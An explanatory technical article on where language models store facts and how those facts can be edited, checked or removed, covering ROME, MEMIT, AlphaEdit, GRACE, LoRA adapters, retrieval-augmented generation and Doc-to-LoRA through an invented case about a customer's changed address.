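# Updating, auditing and removing facts stored in language models

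## Where does a language model keep a fact, and what can be done to it?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When someone asks it where a person lives or who governs a country, the answer can come from two places. The model may hold the fact in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set by training. Or the system around the model may look the fact up in a store of documents and add the text it finds to the model's input. Facts change, and people sometimes want facts about themselves removed. How one updates, checks for or removes a fact depends heavily on which of the two places holds it.

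In this invented example, a company runs an assistant based on a language model, and its records list Anna Keller as living in Basel. After she moves to Lyon, the assistant should answer "Lyon" when asked where she lives. Later she asks the company to erase the fact altogether. Updating and then erasing an address in a filing cabinet would take five minutes, but in a language model each step is a separate technical problem.

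### From the prompt to the next token

The text given to a model is called the prompt. Software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers; Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, has 32. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Both parts mainly multiply the vectors by large tables of weights. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

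For the prompt "Anna Keller lives in", a model might give "Basel" a probability of 0.7 and "Zurich" 0.1, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The fact is "in" the model only in the sense that, given a suitable prompt, the weights make "Basel" more probable. Facts stored this way form the model's parametric memory ("parameter" is another word for weight). Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so parametric memory stays as training left it until somebody changes them on purpose.

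### Keys and values in the feed-forward layers

An influential account of where the facts sit comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Feed-forward layers contain about two-thirds of the weights in a transformer, the standard design for language models. Leaving out minor terms, such a layer turns an input vector x into

FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V = Σᵢ f(x·kᵢ) vᵢ

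Here K and V are two weight matrices. Each row kᵢ of K acts as a key, and the product x·kᵢ is large when the input x matches a certain pattern. The function f sets negative results to zero. Each row vᵢ of V is the value paired with kᵢ, and the layer adds up the values, weighting each by how well its key matched the input. The sum raises the probability of some tokens and lowers that of others.

To find out what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of them from a 16-layer model with 247 million weights, very small by present standards. Graduate students looked at the 25 text fragments that activated each key most strongly and found at least one recurring pattern for every key. One key responded to fragments ending in a time range, another to text about television shows. In the upper layers, the token that a value promoted most was the one that came next in up to 3.5% of cases,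 compared with 0.0004% by chance. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes the layers as keys and values, and this description underlies much of model editing, which computes a small change to existing weights to alter one fact or a batch of facts.

A layer blends the values of many key-value pairs rather than keeping a separate entry for Keller. In the same experiments, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 pairs in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any single value. It follows that the average pair responds to between 10% and 50% of all inputs. Suppose an engineer adds an amount Δ to one value vᵢ to turn Basel into Lyon. The layer's output then shifts by f(x·kᵢ)Δ for every input x that activates the key, including inputs that have nothing to do with Keller.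 *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) warns that even a targeted update may disturb other behaviour, because the same weights support many facts.

A single fact also spreads over several layers. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". To reduce the computation to the layers it needed, they replaced the internal vectors for Merkel with those for Bill Gates at chosen layers and checked whether the model still answered "German". On average, about six steps remained in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the input as one, and the layers were often not adjacent. For roughly 80% of the facts, they found another set of layers that could do the same job. They leave open whether models use these alternative sets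 in normal operation, since the sets appeared under intervention. A change that blocks one set might leave another able to retrieve the fact.

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched for single neurons (each one key-value pair) tied to one person or place. In Qwen2.5-7B, they reversed the activity of the neuron they had matched to Barack Obama, and a normalised score for recalling facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump barely changed. The effect held for 131 of 200 well-known entities, but it was weaker in the other six models they tried. These results are still compatible with the distributed picture, because such a neuron seems to give access to an entity's identity rather than to any one fact. If there were a Keller neuron, silencing it would block recall of her employer and birthday as well as her address.

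### Adapters

Since shared weights are risky to alter, one can freeze them and put the new material alongside. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed adding to a weight matrix W the product of two thin matrices:

W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Training adjusts only B and A. The rank r is much smaller than d or k. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix contains a million numbers, whereas with r = 8, B and A together contain 16,000. But BA can then change what the layer computes along at most eight independent directions. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues reduced the file that stores one adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using r = 4 and adapting only some of the attention matrices.

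The pair B and A is called an adapter. It is part of parametric memory because the model computes with W' and doesn't receive the fact as text. Unlike the rest of parametric memory, it can be separated from the other weights. An operator can merge BA into W so that the model runs as fast as before, then subtract BA later to recover W if someone has kept a copy of the adapter. The operator can also store the adapter separately and attach it when needed. B and A are usually trained on examples, but a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs another network's weights, can compute them from a document in under a second.

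If an adapter was trained only on Keller's file, detaching it removes what that file contributed but leaves anything W already held about her. If one adapter was trained on the files of a thousand customers, their facts share B and A much as other facts share W.

### Records outside the model

Retrieval memory keeps the fact out of the weights entirely, as a record that the system searches at question time. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the name for answering with its help, retrieval-augmented generation or RAG. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, and a neural network converted each passage into a vector in advance. From there the loop has three steps:

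1. **Search.** Another network converts the question into a vector, and the system finds the passages whose vectors match it best, typically five or ten.
2. **Insert.** The system places the passages next to the question in the model's input. Lewis and colleagues paired the question with one passage at a time and combined the resulting probabilities; a system can also put several passages into one prompt.
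3. **Answer.** The model computes next-token probabilities from the question and the passages together.

The same team tested whether changing the store changes the answers. They listed 82 political offices, such as President of Peru, whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. They then gave a model with 400 million weights a copy of Wikipedia from one date or the other. The model correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders with the 2016 copy and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 copy. When the copy and the year did not match, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%. Swapping the store therefore updated the answers without changing the weights, though close to a third of the answers were wrong even with the right copy.

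A model with a store still draws on facts in its weights. Lewis and colleagues tested a model on one set of questions and found that it was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer. Some of those answers may have come from clues in the passages, but the rest had to come from the weights. If Keller's address was on a web page in the training data, deleting the company's record does not remove the trace of it left in the weights.

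The prompt also holds a copy of the record while the model answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, call this contextual memory and report that researchers disagree on whether a document in a RAG system counts as external or contextual. It is simplest to classify by location. The record in the store is retrieval memory, which persists. The copy in the prompt is contextual memory, which lasts for one answer or one conversation unless the operator keeps logs.

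### Adding, overriding, removing, checking

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, write a change to a model as θ' = F(θ, k), where θ is the weights, k is a piece of knowledge and F is the editing procedure. They distinguish insertion (∅ → k), modification (k → k') and erasure (k → ∅), and require each to leave all other knowledge unchanged. Taken literally, this requirement is too strict. After an edit changes Keller's city to Lyon, the model should also place her in France, which is a separate piece of knowledge.

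Adding a fact means that a system with no information about Keller now answers "Basel". Somebody does this by writing a record in retrieval memory, or by changing the weights or attaching an adapter in parametric memory. Overriding a fact means that the system must answer "Lyon" where it used to answer "Basel", which is much harder to achieve in the weights. Cheng, Shi and Li (2026), in *The Override Gap*, used a hypernetwork to turn documents into adapters for Gemma-2B, a model of about 2 billion weights. The adapted model answered about 97% of questions on new facts correctly. When the document contradicted something deeply established, such as the capital of a major country, the model gave the document's answer only 46.4% of the time. They attribute this to competition between the two answers, in which the old answer's advantage grows with how often it appeared in training. A private person's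 address appears rarely, so Keller's move should be among the easier cases. In retrieval memory, the engineer replaces the record, and the hard part is finding every outdated copy.

Removal is the operation people most often confuse with others. After removal, the system should give neither "Lyon" nor "Basel". Machine unlearning in the strict sense changes a trained model so that it behaves as if the chosen data had never been in its training set. *Position* (2026), a paper on loose use of the term "unlearning", argues that this differs from making a model refuse a question, lowering the probability of a particular string or overwriting an answer with a replacement. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, separates methods that aim at removal from those that aim only at suppression, where the model may still encode the fact but no longer states it. For example, an assistant that replies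 "I cannot share Anna Keller's address" has not removed the address, and its reply suggests that there is one to share.

Checking what a model stores doesn't change it, but a direct question is a poor way to check. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when given the original text up to the missing words, and as known only if it could also answer differently phrased questions, including reversed ones. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts but, without reasoning before they answered, failed to recall between a quarter and a third. So if the assistant cannot say where Keller lives, the address may still be in the weights, and another prompt may bring it out. A correct answer doesn't prove that the model stores the fact either, since it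 can infer or guess a city from other facts. An engineer can check a store by searching for the record and reading it.

Deliberate removal also differs from unintended forgetting, the loss of other knowledge or skill as a side effect of an update. If the company erases Keller's address and the assistant can no longer say which country Basel is in, the second loss is damage. Adding or overriding a fact can cause unintended forgetting too. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an extreme form, in which removal that is too strong leaves a model producing strings of dots whatever the prompt. The paper's explanation is that unlearning penalises whole passages, including the many ordinary words around the target fact. Researchers therefore test whether the model has lost answers from a forget set, the data to remove, and kept answers from a retain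 set, the data whose effect should stay.

### What Keller and the company need to know

*Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, rates outside stores strongest on provenance (the record of where a fact came from), permissions and deletion logs, and parametric memory weakest on auditing and deletion. These ratings are not measurements, and the parametric category includes temporary caches as well as weights. Suppose the company has to choose between editing the weights, attaching an adapter made from Keller's file and keeping the file in a searchable store. Which option most reliably gets the assistant to answer "Lyon", even when a question only implies the address, and what else does each one damage? If a customer disputes an answer, can anyone trace it to its source record and to whoever added that record? When Keller asks for erasure,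 is the fact removed, or does the model only stop stating it? After the company tells her the fact is gone, what can the system, the company's engineers or an outsider without access to the weights verify?

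## How does model editing rewrite a fact in the weights?

Suppose the company wants its assistant to answer "Lyon" without retraining the model or attaching anything to it. The best-studied methods of model editing follow a procedure called locate-then-edit. An engineer finds the layers that carry the fact, works out which internal pattern stands for Anna Keller and which layer output would lead to "Lyon", and solves an equation for the weight change that makes the pattern produce that output. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the basic version, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Newer editors get better results but keep most of its steps.

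### Finding the layer

Meng and colleagues located facts with a method they call causal tracing, in which they damaged a model's input and then repaired the computation one piece at a time. They tested GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". Without any damage, the model gave the correct next token an average probability of 27%. When they added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, the average fell to 8.5%. They then kept the noise but restored a single internal vector from the undamaged run, at one layer and one token. If the probability recovered, the answer depended on information in that vector.

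Apart from the final token of the prompt, where strong recovery was expected, recovery was strongest at the last token of the subject's name, in the middle layers. Restoring the vector there at layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points lost. Most of this recovery came from feed-forward layers. Meng and colleagues conclude that once the model has processed "Keller", its middle feed-forward layers add the information about her stored in the weights, and attention later copies it to the end of the prompt.

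ROME uses one layer for every fact, chosen from the average search results, rather than repeating the search each time. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, it uses layer 6. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) disputes that causal tracing shows which layer to edit, and Hochman and colleagues' alternative sets of layers give another reason to doubt it. A successful edit shows that the chosen layer can influence the answer, but not that the fact was stored there.

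### A key for Keller and a value for Lyon

ROME edits the feed-forward layer's second matrix, W, which holds the values in Geva and colleagues' account. ROME uses the word "key" slightly differently from them. Its key, k, is the layer's whole list of activations in response to a name, and the layer's output is the product Wk.

To compute k, the engineer runs the model on 50 short random texts, each followed by "Anna Keller", and averages the activations at the last token of her name. Averaging reduces the influence of the preceding words.

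Gradient descent finds the target value v. It adjusts a vector until substituting it for the layer's output at "Keller" makes the model continue "Anna Keller lives in" with "Lyon". A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Anna Keller is a" close to what they were, so that the model doesn't start treating her as a city. The weights don't change during this search.

### Solving for the weight change

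The new matrix must send k to v and disturb the other keys as little as possible. Let K hold those other keys as columns, let M hold the outputs that belong to them, and let C = KKᵀ. C summarizes how strongly other text uses each direction among the keys, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from a sample of Wikipedia. The problem is then to

minimize ‖(W + ΔW)K − M‖² subject to (W + ΔW)k = v.

They assume that training left W as the best least-squares fit to the old pairs, which means WC = MKᵀ. The method of Lagrange multipliers adds an unknown column vector Λ for the constraint and gives (W + ΔW)C = MKᵀ + Λkᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves ΔW·C = Λkᵀ, so ΔW = Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. The constraint fixes Λ, and the result is

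ΔW = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The column v − Wk is the correction, the difference between the output the layer should give for Keller and the output it gives now. The row (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, after the division, determines how much of the correction each key receives. A column times a row is a matrix of rank one, so ROME's update has the same form as an adapter with r = 1, except that a formula produces it and the engineer adds it straight into W. For any other key q, the output moves by the correction multiplied by

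s(q) = (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

This number is 1 for Keller's own key. Ideally it would be 0 for everyone else's.

### An example in two dimensions

Real keys have thousands of entries, but two are enough to see what happens. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that the layer returns each key unchanged. Keller's key is k = (0.6, 0.8) and the target is v = (1, 0). The correction is (1, 0) − (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, −0.8), and k has length 1, so

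ΔW = (0.4, −0.8)ᵀ(0.6, 0.8), with rows (0.24, 0.32) and (−0.48, −0.64).

Adding this to W gives a matrix with rows (1.24, 0.32) and (−0.48, 0.36), which sends k to (1, 0) as required. The key (0.8, −0.6) is perpendicular to k, so s = 0 and its output stays the same. But suppose another customer, Peter Baumann, has the key (1, 0). Then s = 0.6, so his output moves by 60% of Keller's correction, from (1, 0) to (1.24, −0.48). The assistant may now get his address wrong, depending on how the later layers process the shifted vector.

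The matrix C can reduce this side effect. If ordinary text used Baumann's direction more heavily, C might have 4 and 1 on its diagonal. Then C⁻¹k = (0.15, 0.8), and his output would move by only 21% of the correction. The perpendicular key, which the first update did not affect, would now move by 49% of the correction in the opposite direction. C shifts the disturbance towards keys that are rare in the sample, which may well include a private person's key.

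### Many edits at once

ROME changes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands of facts with a method named MEMIT. The keys of all the new facts become the columns of a matrix K₁, their corrections become the columns of R, and the update for one layer is

ΔW = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ has the same role as C, but it is multiplied by a constant that sets how much the old keys count relative to the new ones. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out that ROME forces k to map exactly to v, while MEMIT only minimizes the squared error. In the two-dimensional example with C₀ as the identity, MEMIT's formula would move Keller's output only halfway to v, from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.4).

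MEMIT also spreads each update across several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J), so that no single matrix has to change very much. It first computes what the internal vector at layer 8 should be for each new fact. It then updates layer 3 to supply one-sixth of the difference between the current vector and this target. Because that change alters the input to every later layer, MEMIT runs the model again before updating layer 4 to supply one-fifth of the remaining difference, and so on up to layer 8, which supplies the rest.

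In one test, Meng and colleagues wrote 10,000 false facts into GPT-J in 7.4 hours. The new answer became more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases, and in 88.6% when they rephrased the prompt. When they instead applied ROME 10,000 times in a row, the new answer was more probable in 50.2% of cases with the original prompt, about the same as chance.

### Protecting other facts exactly

ROME and MEMIT limit how much an edit changes the layer's output for other keys, on average. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to prevent any change for a chosen set of keys. If the columns of K₀ are those keys, it requires ΔW·K₀ = 0, so that the layer's output for them stays the same. The directions that satisfy this condition form a null space, and AlphaEdit projects each update onto it.

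To protect Baumann's key (1, 0) in the example, the first column of ΔW has to be zero. The correction then depends only on the second entry of Keller's key, 0.8, so the second column must be (0.4, −0.8) / 0.8 = (0.5, −1). The norm of an update, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, measures its overall size. It rises from √0.8 ≈ 0.894 for the plain update to √1.25 ≈ 1.118 for this one, an increase of 25%.

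| Key | Output before the edit | After the plain update | After the update that protects (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keller, (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Baumann, (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1.24, −0.48) | (1, 0) |
| Perpendicular to Keller, (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.5, 0) |

The last row shows a side effect of the protection. The output for a key that the plain update left unchanged now shifts by 75% of the correction, in the opposite direction. If a fraction p of the length of k lies outside the protected directions, the smallest possible update grows by a factor of 1/p. Here p is 0.8. If it were 0.1, the update would be ten times as large as the plain one. In two dimensions, protecting the perpendicular key as well as Baumann's would make any edit impossible.

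A real layer has far more dimensions, but Fang and colleagues also protect far more keys. They build K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, which leave hardly any direction completely unused. They therefore treat a direction as free if the sample barely uses it (an eigenvalue of K₀K₀ᵀ below 0.01), so the protection is only approximate. They also penalize large updates, so the layer maps the edited key close to v but not exactly to it.

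### Four measures of an edit

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) evaluates edited models on four measures, each calculated as a share of test prompts.

- Reliability is the share of edited prompts to which the model gives the new answer, for example "Lyon" after "Anna Keller lives in".
- Generalization is the same share for rephrased prompts, such as "Which city is Anna Keller's home?"
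- Locality is the share of unrelated prompts, such as "Peter Baumann lives in", to which the edited model gives the same answer as the original model. If the original had his city wrong, the edited model scores by repeating the mistake.
- Portability is the share of correct answers to questions that depend on the edit, such as which country Keller lives in, or where "A. Keller" lives if that is another name for her.

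Other papers call reliability "efficacy" and locality "specificity", and they may score them differently. Many use CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements that the ROME team compiled. On CounterFact, an edit succeeds if the new answer is more probable than the old one. A model that gives the new answer "Lyon" a probability of 2% and the old answer "Basel" 1% would pass, even if it never outputs "Lyon". A model that produces nonsense can pass about half the time, so a score near 50% doesn't indicate partial success.

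The choice of unrelated prompts matters just as much. The ROME paper tested locality on zsRE, a set of question-answer pairs, with randomly chosen facts, and every editor scored about the same as the unedited model. CounterFact revealed much more damage because it asks about similar subjects that share the old answer, which for Keller would be other people in Basel. In GPT-J, ordinary fine-tuning on the new statement made the new answer more likely than the old one for every edited prompt. But the correct answer was still more likely for only 10.3% of the similar subjects, compared with 83.0% before the edit and 78.9% after a ROME edit.

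In one example of the difference in generated text, Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine in GPT-2 XL. After an edit with MEND, an earlier method, the model also placed the physicist Robert Millikan in medicine. After a ROME edit, the model still placed Millikan in astronomy, the same mistake it had made before the edit, but it credited Curie with inventing the first vaccine. An edited model may invent details to go with the new fact.

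### What newer editors changed

AlphaEdit restricts the directions in which an update can point. Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models*, changed other steps. Their editor, NSE, always computes the target value with the original weights, because they found that targets computed with already edited weights degrade the model over many rounds. It then updates only the part of the matrix that belongs to the neurons most active for the subject, and tries again on any fact that is still too far from its target. Both teams made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100:

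| Editor | Reliability (%) | Generalization (%) | Locality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| NSE | 96.1 | 78.4 | 87.7 |

NSE and AlphaEdit both improve greatly on the 2022 methods, but neither beats the other on every measure. NSE's edits hardly affect similar subjects, while AlphaEdit's carry over better to rephrased prompts. AlphaEdit is also more reliable on zsRE, at 94.5% to NSE's 62.3%. Despite the null space, AlphaEdit's locality on CounterFact still falls by more than 20 points. One likely reason is that people similar to the edited subject have similar keys, which the sample of 100,000 facts may not cover well.

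Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same three scores on Llama 3 8B. They also tried AlphaEdit on models that its inventors had not used. It worked on Qwen2.5-3B, with a reliability of 99.8%, but reached only 45.3% on Gemma-2-2B. Gemma 2 rescales the output of each feed-forward layer before passing it on, and they suspect that this breaks the calculation, which assumes that the layer contributes Wk unchanged. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3, which has 3.8 billion weights, but the test may be at fault, since even the unedited model got only 2% of the zsRE questions right. They also found that the protection weakens after about 5,000 edits, and that edited models could score well on probabilities while writing incoherent text. They couldn't establish whether the edits or a fault in the published code caused the incoherence.

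In *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, Xu, Ma and colleagues introduce MOSE, an editor that replaces W with RW instead of adding an update to W. R is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. Multiplying by R therefore preserves the norm of W and its condition number, the ratio between the most and the least that W stretches a vector. Both tend to grow as added updates accumulate. On three models of 7 to 13 billion weights, they report editing scores 12% better than those of earlier methods, with 96% of general ability retained.

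A stable matrix can still disturb other facts. In the two-dimensional example, the rotation that takes Keller's output to (1, 0) also takes Baumann's from (1, 0) to (0.6, −0.8). Since rotations preserve angles, no rotation can take both outputs to (1, 0). A real layer has more dimensions, and MOSE optimizes for the best compromise between the new facts and the old ones.

### Why Keller may still live in Switzerland

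Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested portability, which the results so far do not cover, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They built a test set of 5,000 edits with questions about their consequences. For example, when the footballer Lionel Messi moves from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, his league and country of residence also change. The three editing methods they tried on five models usually changed the fact itself but often got its consequences wrong. Larger models handled the consequences better, and edits to frequently mentioned subjects led to more logical errors.

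The way ROME computes v may explain this. The search rewards "Lyon" after "Anna Keller lives in", but nothing in it rewards "France" after "Anna Keller's country of residence is". The edit would still carry over if the model answered the country question by first retrieving Lyon and then looking up Lyon's country in a later layer. But the weights may also link Keller directly to Switzerland, and if that link survives the edit, the assistant places her in both Lyon and Switzerland.

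Reversed questions have a simpler problem. For "Which customer lives in Lyon?", the layer receives a key for Lyon, and the update barely acts on that key unless it overlaps with Keller's. Meng and colleagues note that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits. The same problem arises if "A. Keller" produces a different key from "Anna Keller".

*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) relates the failures to gradients. The gradient of a fact is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the fact's probability fastest. Let g₁ be the gradient for "Keller lives in Lyon" and g₂ the gradient for "Keller lives in France". A small step along g₁ changes the log-probability of the second statement roughly in proportion to the dot product g₁·g₂. The edit therefore barely raises the second statement's probability if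 the gradients are nearly perpendicular, and lowers it if they point in opposite directions.

Questions that combine the edited fact with another one are among the hardest, and *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that performance falls further as the number of steps increases. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to carry an edit over to related facts. For example, a rule that a person who lives in a city also lives in that city's country would add "Keller lives in France" to the list of edits. But someone has to supply the rules, and each extra edit can have its own side effects. No rule can settle some related facts, such as whether Keller changed employers when she moved.

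### Editors that leave the original weights alone

Another group of editors avoids changing shared weights. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) freezes the model and adds a lookup table, or codebook, beside one layer. Each entry's key is the vector that entered the layer when the model read the question whose answer needs correcting. Its value is a vector trained to replace the layer's output so that the model answers correctly, and its radius sets how close another question must come to count as the same one. When a question arrives, GRACE finds the nearest key. If the distance is smaller than that key's radius, the value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise the layer runs as it did before.

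GRACE adds a new entry when a correction is far from all existing keys. If the correction is close to a key with the same answer, GRACE expands that key's radius to include it. If the answers differ, GRACE adds a new entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the keys. A T5 model with 60 million weights needed 137 entries for 1,000 corrections, and its score on its original test questions fell from 0.72 to 0.69. GPT-2 XL needed 1,341 entries for 1,392 corrections because almost every correction had its own text.

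GRACE edits often fail when a question is rephrased. In *Navigating the Dual Facets*, Lin, Beigi and colleagues (2024) used GRACE to make 100 edits to LLaMA-2-7B. The model's average over eight general benchmarks didn't change, and it answered 99.8% of the edited questions correctly in their original wording, but only 30.2% when they were rephrased. They give the example of a model that has learned the answer to "who is the CEO of Apple?" but fails on "Who leads Apple as CEO?" The edits may explain little of even that 30.2%, because an unedited Llama 3 8B gets about 36% on rephrased questions from the same dataset.

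Jiang and colleagues report a far lower figure for GRACE on Llama 3 8B, 0.09% on rephrased CounterFact prompts against 90.7% on the edited ones. The 0.09% is doubtful because GRACE gives the unedited model's answer when a question matches no entry in the codebook, and the unedited model scored 10.6% on the rephrased prompts. GRACE was probably scored differently. Still, both experiments found that its edits rarely work when the prompt is reworded.

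A larger radius would catch more rephrasings, but Lin and colleagues warn that it also harms the model's other abilities. With a small radius, the assistant might answer "Lyon" to "Where does Anna Keller live?" but "Basel" to "Which city is Anna Keller's home?" With a large one, it might also answer "Lyon" when someone asks about Anna Kellner. A radius can avoid both errors only if rephrasings of one question lie closer together inside the model than questions about different people, and GRACE does not arrange them that way.

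## How does a hypernetwork turn a document into weights?

The editors described so far need each new fact as a short statement with a subject and an answer. A company is more likely to have a document, such as a letter in which Anna Keller gives her new address in Lyon, the date of her move and the name of her landlord. A hypernetwork computes an adapter from the whole letter, and with this adapter the model should answer questions about the letter without having it in the prompt. Researchers call this internalizing the document.

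Hypernetworks were first used to edit single facts. *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov, 2026) describes MEND, a 2022 editor that computes the gradient for a new fact, as ordinary training would, and uses a hypernetwork to convert it into a better weight change. A 2025 successor, PropMEND, trained the hypernetwork so that its edits also update the fact's consequences. Both methods change the model's own weights and tend to become unstable beyond about 1,000 facts. Newer hypernetworks read the text itself and leave the original weights unchanged.

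### Context distillation

Most of the newer work builds on context distillation, which uses one model in two roles. The teacher receives a document and a question. The student starts as a copy of the teacher but receives only the question. Training then changes the student's weights until its answers match the teacher's. If θ stands for the original weights, θ' for the student's weights, c for the document, x for a question and y for an answer, the objective is to

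minimize over θ' the average of KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_θ'(y | x) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For distributions p and q it equals Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y)), and it is zero only when the two are the same. Suppose "Lyon" and "Basel" are the only possible answers. The teacher, with the letter in its prompt, gives Lyon a probability of 0.9 and Basel 0.1, while the student, without the letter, gives Lyon 0.1 and Basel 0.9. The divergence is 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9) ≈ 1.76. If training brings the student to 0.8 for Lyon and 0.2 for Basel, the divergence falls to about 0.04.

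The average has to cover many questions, usually written by a language model, because a student trained on only one question may learn that answer and nothing else. The teacher also limits what the student can learn. If the teacher reads the letter and still answers "Basel", the student will learn to answer "Basel" too.

In this form, the company would need a new training run for every document. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Doc-to-LoRA* with Gemma-2-2B on SQuAD, a set of questions about short Wikipedia passages. Writing the questions and training on them took more than 100 seconds and 40 gigabytes of memory per passage.

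### One pass through Doc-to-LoRA

Charakorn and colleagues' own system, Doc-to-LoRA, does the training in advance. It trains a hypernetwork H, with weights φ, on a large collection of documents, and the objective becomes to

minimize over φ the average of KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_θ+H(c)(y | x) )

H(c) is the adapter that the hypernetwork computes from document c. The model's own weights θ never change. Training adjusts the hypernetwork's parameters φ, using millions of documents with about ten questions each, so that its adapters make the student answer like the teacher. The trained hypernetwork then needs only one pass to turn a new document into an adapter. *Instant LLM Updates with Doc-to-LoRA and Text-to-LoRA*, a summary by Sakana AI, which developed the method, describes the training as a one-time step.

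That single pass has four steps:

1. The frozen model reads the document. Each layer produces one vector per token, so a letter of 500 tokens gives 500 vectors per layer.
2. The hypernetwork condenses each layer's vectors into eight by cross-attention. It holds eight learned query vectors, compares each of them with every token's vector, and forms a weighted sum in which the best matches count most. Short and long texts both end up as eight vectors.
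3. Output layers turn each of the eight vectors into one row of A and one column of B, so the product BA has rank 8.
4. The system adds BA, multiplied by a learned scale, to the second matrix of the feed-forward part in each layer. ROME edits the same matrix, though only in one layer.

For a long document, the system cuts the text into chunks and computes a separate adapter for each. It then stacks the A matrices on top of one another and sets the B matrices side by side. By the rules of matrix multiplication, the joined adapter is the sum of the separate ones:

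BA = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + BₙAₙ

Its rank can reach 8n, so a longer document gets more capacity. But the hypernetwork processes each chunk separately. If the letter mentions "my new flat" in one chunk and gives the flat's address in another, the model can only connect the two when it answers a question.

### How much of the document gets through

Charakorn and colleagues first hid a sentence containing a four-digit number in distracting text and asked Gemma-2-2B for the number. They trained a hypernetwork for this task on texts of at most 256 tokens. With the text in its prompt, Gemma-2-2B's accuracy dropped sharply beyond about 8,000 tokens, the most it can process at once. When the hypernetwork turned the text into an adapter and the prompt left the text out, accuracy stayed close to perfect up to about 40,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the prompt required more than 12 gigabytes of extra memory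 and the adapter less than 50 megabytes, but the adapter's accuracy had begun to fall well before that length.

An adapter has to store little information to recall one number from a sentence of known form. On SQuAD, the adapter reached 82.5% of the score that the same model achieved with the passage in its prompt. This figure is a ratio of two word-overlap scores, not an accuracy. If the model scored 80 with the passage, it would score 66 with the adapter. The ratio was about 91% on ROPES, which tests whether a model can apply background information to a new situation, but only 66% on DROP, which requires operations such as counting over the details of a passage.

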